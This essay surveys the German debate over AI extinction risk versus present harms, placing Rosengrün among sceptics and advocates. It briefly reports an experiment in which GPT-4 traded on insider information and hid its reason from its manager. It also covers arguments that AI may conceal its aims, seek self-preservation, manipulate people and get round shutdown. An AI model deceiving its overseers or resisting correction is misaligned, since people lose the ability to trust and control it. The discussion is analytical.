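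Bareis and colleagues also say that resources spent on one possible future are inevitably lost to other problems. This is true of a particular hour or euro, but it does not follow that present harms will receive less overall. To show that, someone would have to find proposals on bias or surveillance that failed because legislators were occupied with extinction risk. Bareis and colleagues name no such proposal in their argument about policy.

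### Whether the two sides need to compete

Calling existential risk a "distraction" from present harms assumes that it matters less than they do. Häggström therefore thinks the dispute depends on whether the risk is real. If it is a "ghost story", as Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, has called it, even a little money spent on it is wasted. But moving some resources to it may be sensible if the risk is real, even when other work suffers. The distraction argument cannot replace a response to Bostrom's argument, because its conclusion depends on whether Bostrom is wrong.

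Häggström expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but he reports that in the literature such demands come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He considers the two sides natural allies, since both want developers to proceed with caution, while accelerationists want them to go faster. He grants that an alliance is harder to believe in because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a warning about extinction and then kept racing to develop AI. He also wants to drop the labels "near-term" and "long-term", because by 2024 many people in the field expected the decisive advances within ten years, which would hardly make the danger a matter for remote generations.

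The two sides also share the technical problem of controlling AI systems. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote soon after ChatGPT's release that the leading companies did not know how to control their AIs. A developer who can't reliably stop a model from producing racist insults has no good reason to expect a much more capable model to obey.

Experiments on existing models have made this connection more concrete. Häggström points to one by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023), who had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulated company. The model received an insider tip and traded on it, although management disapproved of insider trading. It then hid the real reason for the trade when it reported to its manager, without having been instructed to deceive.

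Bostrom warned in 2014 that a machine might hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them. GPT-4's deception was far more limited, and Häggström calls such cases isolated and relatively harmless, though he worries that a larger model might learn to deceive more broadly in pursuit of a hidden goal. But a model that misleads its users is already a problem for them, and the same failure would make a more capable system dangerous, so research on deception is work on both present harms and long-term risk.

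The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put present institutions first without relying on the distraction argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform societies, and argue against treating AI as a potentially superintelligent entity. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They recommend that policy focus mainly on resilience, so that societies can withstand harm from AI and recover from it.

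Resilience is attractive partly because people can support it without agreeing about the future. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is safer whether the cause is a criminal using AI or a system that nobody controls. Bostrom could reply that no amount of resilience would stop a machine that had gained a decisive lead. That objection holds only if one system can pull so far ahead before people and institutions adapt, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

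## Rosengrün's place in the German debate

It was not unusual for a German academic to doubt superintelligence when Rosengrün published his book and essay in 2021. In December of that year, Humm, Lingner and two co-editors introduced a special issue of TATuP with *KI-Systeme*. TATuP is a journal of technology assessment, the field that studies a technology's effects on society and how policy can shape them. The editors wrote that most professional assessments of AI were far more sober than the claims that reached the media. They knew of no evidence that "strong AI" was possible, and did not think it was within reach in any case.

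The editors used "strong AI" to mean applications that develop themselves further on their own, which is closer to I. J. Good's self-improving machine than to John Searle's machine with a mind. They named Kurzweil and Bostrom among those who had made exaggerated claims, and recalled Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast that within ten years computers wouldn't even keep us as pets. Such failed forecasts are good evidence that AI researchers are bad at predicting dates, but weak evidence about what machines will eventually do. The editors' remark about evidence is also out of date, since AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of the models it runs on.

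Their point about consciousness has held up better. They argued that people who expect to build a conscious AI reduce consciousness to a set of functions and leave out the quality of experience. Rosengrün raises a more basic question by asking which object is supposed to have the functions or the experience.

### Other reasons for doubt

The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Künstliche Intelligenz zwischen Mythos und Kritik* (2024), a brochure for general readers, describes strong AI and the singularity as science fiction so far, and everything built to date as weak AI limited to specific tasks. The latter description already fit chatbots poorly in 2024, when a single one could translate a letter, write software and explain a tax form.

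The brochure's better argument comes from Joseph Weizenbaum. Users' trust in ELIZA bothered him less than the psychotherapists who considered using such programs on patients. He feared that people who ascribe human qualities to computers will end up judging people against computers. The institute's example is parcel delivery, where companies have announced for years that robots and drones will soon take over, and couriers, afraid of being replaced, have worked faster and faster. The institute gives no figures, and competition between retailers could also explain the speed. Still, the example shows how a forecast could do harm even if it never comes true.

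Weizenbaum also thought that people should not give computers certain tasks, even if computers can do them. Advances in capability cannot refute this position, so it is stronger than one that relies on a list of failed predictions.

Julian Nida-Rümelin, a philosopher and former state minister for culture, set out digital humanism in a 2018 book of that name. His colleague Dorothea Winter explains it in Alethea Talks' *Dorothea Winter* (2025). On this view, machines follow programmed rules, whereas people can understand reasons, weigh them and take responsibility for their actions. Calling a machine an author or holding it responsible would therefore be a category error. Nida-Rümelin therefore rejects the transhumanist idea of overcoming humanity and wants governments to shape technology so that it strengthens freedom and democracy. Winter adds that if people submit to AI, they will really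 be submitting to the economic and political structures that determine how it is used.

The organisers of Rosengrün's Berlin talk gave him the same label, but his argument in the essay is different. If someone specified exactly which processor and which running program they meant by "this AI", that would answer much of Rosengrün's objection but none of Nida-Rümelin's, because that system would still not understand reasons.

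The phrase "programmed rules" is a weak point in Nida-Rümelin's argument. Engineers write the procedure a neural network uses to learn, but nobody writes the rules it ends up with, and it may do things that no one intended. He can reply that people are still responsible. That is a sound principle for a court, but it does not ensure that the people responsible can control the network.

### Critics of the politics

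AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the social effects of automated systems, objects more to the political effects of the idea of a thinking machine than to the idea itself. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), Müller and Spielkamp say that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus. They mainly criticise longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions. They also criticise effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good.

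They first accuse both sides of the AGI debate of technological determinism. In their account, the assumption that AGI may exist one day comes to be treated as fact, and policy then has to adapt to it, although governments could try to bring AGI about or prevent it. The accusation fits executives who announce that AGI is merely an engineering problem, but not all of its targets. One example they cite is an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky whose title demands that "we" shut AI development down, which would make no sense if AGI were inevitable.

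Müller and Spielkamp's second objection is to calculations that weigh extinction risk by the number of future lives at stake. If the future will contain a trillion people, for example, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on average. In such a calculation, a large enough future outweighs any present concern. Müller and Spielkamp reply that the probabilities are guesses collected from experts, unlike the observed frequencies of a coin toss. They add that the calculation leaves out human dignity and justice because nobody can put a number on them.

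This is a good argument against basing every decision on the far future. It is less effective against concern about AI in general, which doesn't depend on there being a trillion future people. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today would mean about eighty million expected deaths. That 1% would still be a guess, but governments also have to guess when they prepare for a war or a new virus.

Müller and Spielkamp argue that violations of human rights could erode democracy, and that weakened states might then fail to cooperate against a threat to everybody. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI and think longtermists neglect it, though they concede that the charge of bias needs empirical research. If they are right, some work on present harms also addresses existential risk. They still believe the two camps will stay at odds as long as longtermists give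 extinction overwhelming weight. Olle Häggström, however, considers the camps natural allies.

Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher and mathematician at Osnabrück, goes further and connects the ideas of influential people in AI with authoritarian politics. In *Bei SRF Sternstunde Philosophie*, Mühlhoff (2026) summarises a conversation about the real dangers of AI, which Swiss television broadcast on 8 November 2026. He names the growing entanglement of technology companies with the state, the use of AI to sort people, and fascist tendencies in the circles around powerful figures in the industry. His book *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus* is about these tendencies. According to the Weizenbaum-Institut, sorting can mean, for example, that banks lend less to women than to men who meet the same criteria, or that border authorities use social media data to classify travellers by risk.

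None of this requires superintelligence, so Mühlhoff's warning would still apply even if every forecast by Kurzweil and Bostrom proved wrong, though it doesn't refute those forecasts.

Like these critics, Rosengrün dislikes talk of AGI as though it already existed, and the title of his 2022 article calls AI a threat to the rule of law. But his essay contains no argument about research funding, moral arithmetic or the ideology of investors.

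### The case for taking catastrophe seriously

Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015) made the opposite case to German readers six years before Rosengrün's book. They argued in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a discussion paper for the Foundation for Effective Altruism, that superintelligence could be an existential risk. One of the six authors was Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher of mind whom Rosengrün cites on the suffering of conscious machines. The paper largely follows Bostrom. It answers the common suggestion that people could simply switch a machine off with his warning that the machine might hide its aims.

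They thought it completely wrong to classify the subject as science fiction. Most of the leading AI researchers in a survey they cited expected human-level AI in the first half of this century. They argued that even someone who distrusted such estimates could not put the probability near zero. Costly precautions against an unlikely event are worthwhile if enough is at stake, and disagreement among experts is a reason to be less sure of one's own opinion. That reason also applies to anyone who is confident of disaster.

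The paper called for more money for safety research and for international collaboration modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It opposed a ban on all risky AI research because its authors expected a ban to drive the work to countries with lower standards. It also discussed credit algorithms that discriminate, job losses, and the American stock market crash of 2010, in which trading programs interacted in ways nobody had foreseen. In this paper, at least, people from the movement that AlgorithmWatch criticises addressed present and distant harms together.

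Metzinger is as scathing about Kurzweil as the sceptics are. In an interview with Stieler (2025), *Das ist sozusagen ein Bug in der Evolution*, he calls immortality technology a hype that returns every two or three years. He thinks companies market it together with AI because nothing sells better to creatures who fear death than a promise of salvation. He calls Kurzweil's idea of nanorobots in the blood "ridiculous, but not entirely harmless".

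In the same interview Metzinger says it is almost certain that AI systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves. His argument, which resembles Bostrom's, is that a system has to exist to keep learning and improving. People are then both a resource and a risk to the system, and it has reason to manipulate them. He adds that this does not mean the machine will fear death or become conscious. "Almost certain" is too strong, because the argument shows only that self-preservation would be useful to a system, and engineers may be able to train systems that don't pursue every useful aim. But Metzinger's position is consistent, because whether people can live for ever and whether a machine will resist being switched off are separate questions.

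Karl von Wendt worries about the second of these. He completed a doctorate on AI in 1988, founded several start-ups and writes novels about AI under the name Karl Olsberg. He prefers to be called an educator rather than an activist. Reinhard Heil interviewed him in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (2024) for TATuP, the journal in which Humm and Lingner had found no evidence for strong AI. Von Wendt defines an uncontrollable AI as one that makes decisions automatically and can get around every measure people use to correct or stop it.

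He explains the danger by comparing it with building a house. The owner may fail to say exactly what they want, the builder wants to do as little as possible for the money, and some defects only show years later. He says these problems are worse with AI because people understand it less well than they understand builders and can't take it to court. Such a system also wouldn't have to match people at everything. It might be unable to fry an egg and still be dangerous if it could plan ahead and was exceptionally good at manipulating people.

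Heil put the columnist Sascha Lobo's version of the distraction argument to von Wendt, which holds that talk of speculative future risks suits the AI companies. Von Wendt understood why people distrust Elon Musk or Sam Altman, but pointed out that many scientists had signed the same warnings, and asked for a debate about arguments instead of motives. He also complained that Germany hardly took existential risk from AI seriously. Heil objected that German institutions had studied many risks of AI, but agreed that loss of control received less attention.

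Von Wendt supports a moratorium on general AI systems and would put the money into specialised ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He said at the time that models like GPT-4 did not yet make and pursue long-term plans. Companies now sell models as agents that work through long tasks on their own, so we are closer to meeting one of the conditions he named for losing control.

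### Four researchers in December 2023

Researchers did not divide neatly into believers and sceptics either. The Science Media Center's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023) is the transcript of a press briefing held a year after the release of ChatGPT. At the briefing, Kristian Kersting, a machine learning researcher in Darmstadt, said he did not expect AGI in the foreseeable future because too many human abilities were missing. He said people laugh when he tells them no system can bake a pizza, but that teaching a machine to do so is hard. He still favoured immediate regulation.

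Holger Hoos of Aachen agreed that AGI was a long way off, and wanted to ban research aimed at it, as Germany bans human cloning. He argued that society was not ready to handle AGI responsibly and that it would make extreme inequality worse. He also thought it was already dangerous that people credit AI systems with abilities the systems lack. He blamed this partly on experts who say "the AI" when they mean a tool, a complaint very close to Rosengrün's.

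Jessica Heesen, a media ethicist at Tübingen, was the most dismissive of catastrophe scenarios. She described OpenAI's talk of alignment as almost a marketing device, in which the company imagines a monster and supplies the weapon against it. She asked whose values AI was supposed to follow, since right-wing populists have human values too. To her, a story in which a machine told to cure lung cancer kills everybody was pure science fiction. But she accepted that feedback loops can cause AI to get out of control, and wanted strict product safety rules for that reason.

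Marcus Liwicki, of Luleå in Sweden, preferred to develop AI for particular uses. He said that language models only reproduce what they have read, a claim that FunSearch undermined later the same month. Hoos had suggested that fully autonomous driving would be a sign that AGI was getting closer, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. The researchers' estimates of what AI still lacked have become outdated much faster than their questions about who should decide what gets built.

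### Moral judgement in 2026

In 2026 part of the German debate moved from whether machines can think to whether they can help people judge right and wrong. In June, in *Kant war ein Schwachkopf*, Christian Bos reported on a three-hour discussion at the phil.Cologne festival, under a headline saying that the philosopher Markus Gabriel wanted to leave moral questions to AI. In *Philosoph Markus Gabriel*, an interview for the same Cologne newspaper, Frank presents the milder claim that AI can improve our moral judgement and asks where the technology's limits should lie.

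Nida-Rümelin could accept a program that points out a consideration someone has overlooked, but only if that person still makes the decision and answers for it.

Andrej Zwitter, a philosopher in Klagenfurt, holds that nobody can program morality into a machine. According to Wiener Online's *Andrej Zwitter KI Ethik* (2026), he thinks ethics comes from having a body and being vulnerable. Even if he is right, a machine's advice need not be bad, since a book has no body either and can still improve its reader's judgement.

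The neuroinformatician Christoph von der Malsburg says in *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen* (Humanistischer Pressedienst, 2026) that machines cannot become truly autonomous without being anchored in a real and social environment. Engineers might one day remove this obstacle, unlike Nida-Rümelin's category error.

### Where Rosengrün stands

Rosengrün's influence on this debate seems modest. The Weizenbaum-Institut includes his book among ten recommended publications and describes it as a broad and accessible introduction, and Heichele cites its section on superintelligence. The recommendation and the citation both present the book as a guide to the subject, but they don't show that others have taken up his own arguments.

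Rosengrün is among the conceptual sceptics about whether machines can think. His essay is more cautious than Nida-Rümelin's position, because he asks what "an AI" is before asking whether one could have a mind. The speaker in the Product Pioneers podcast, almost certainly Rosengrün, went as far as Nida-Rümelin and ruled out consciousness in computers altogether. He contrasts most clearly with Metzinger and his co-authors, who reported a fairly solid expert consensus that machines could in principle be conscious, at least on hardware organised like a brain.

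Rosengrün's view on whether long-term risk deserves policy attention is less clear. He prefers to discuss present social problems, which puts him closer to AlgorithmWatch than to von Wendt, but he does not argue in the essay or the podcast that governments should ignore the longer term. His doubts about machine minds do not settle the question. Hoos, for example, also dislikes the phrase "the AI" but still wants a ban on research that aims at AGI.
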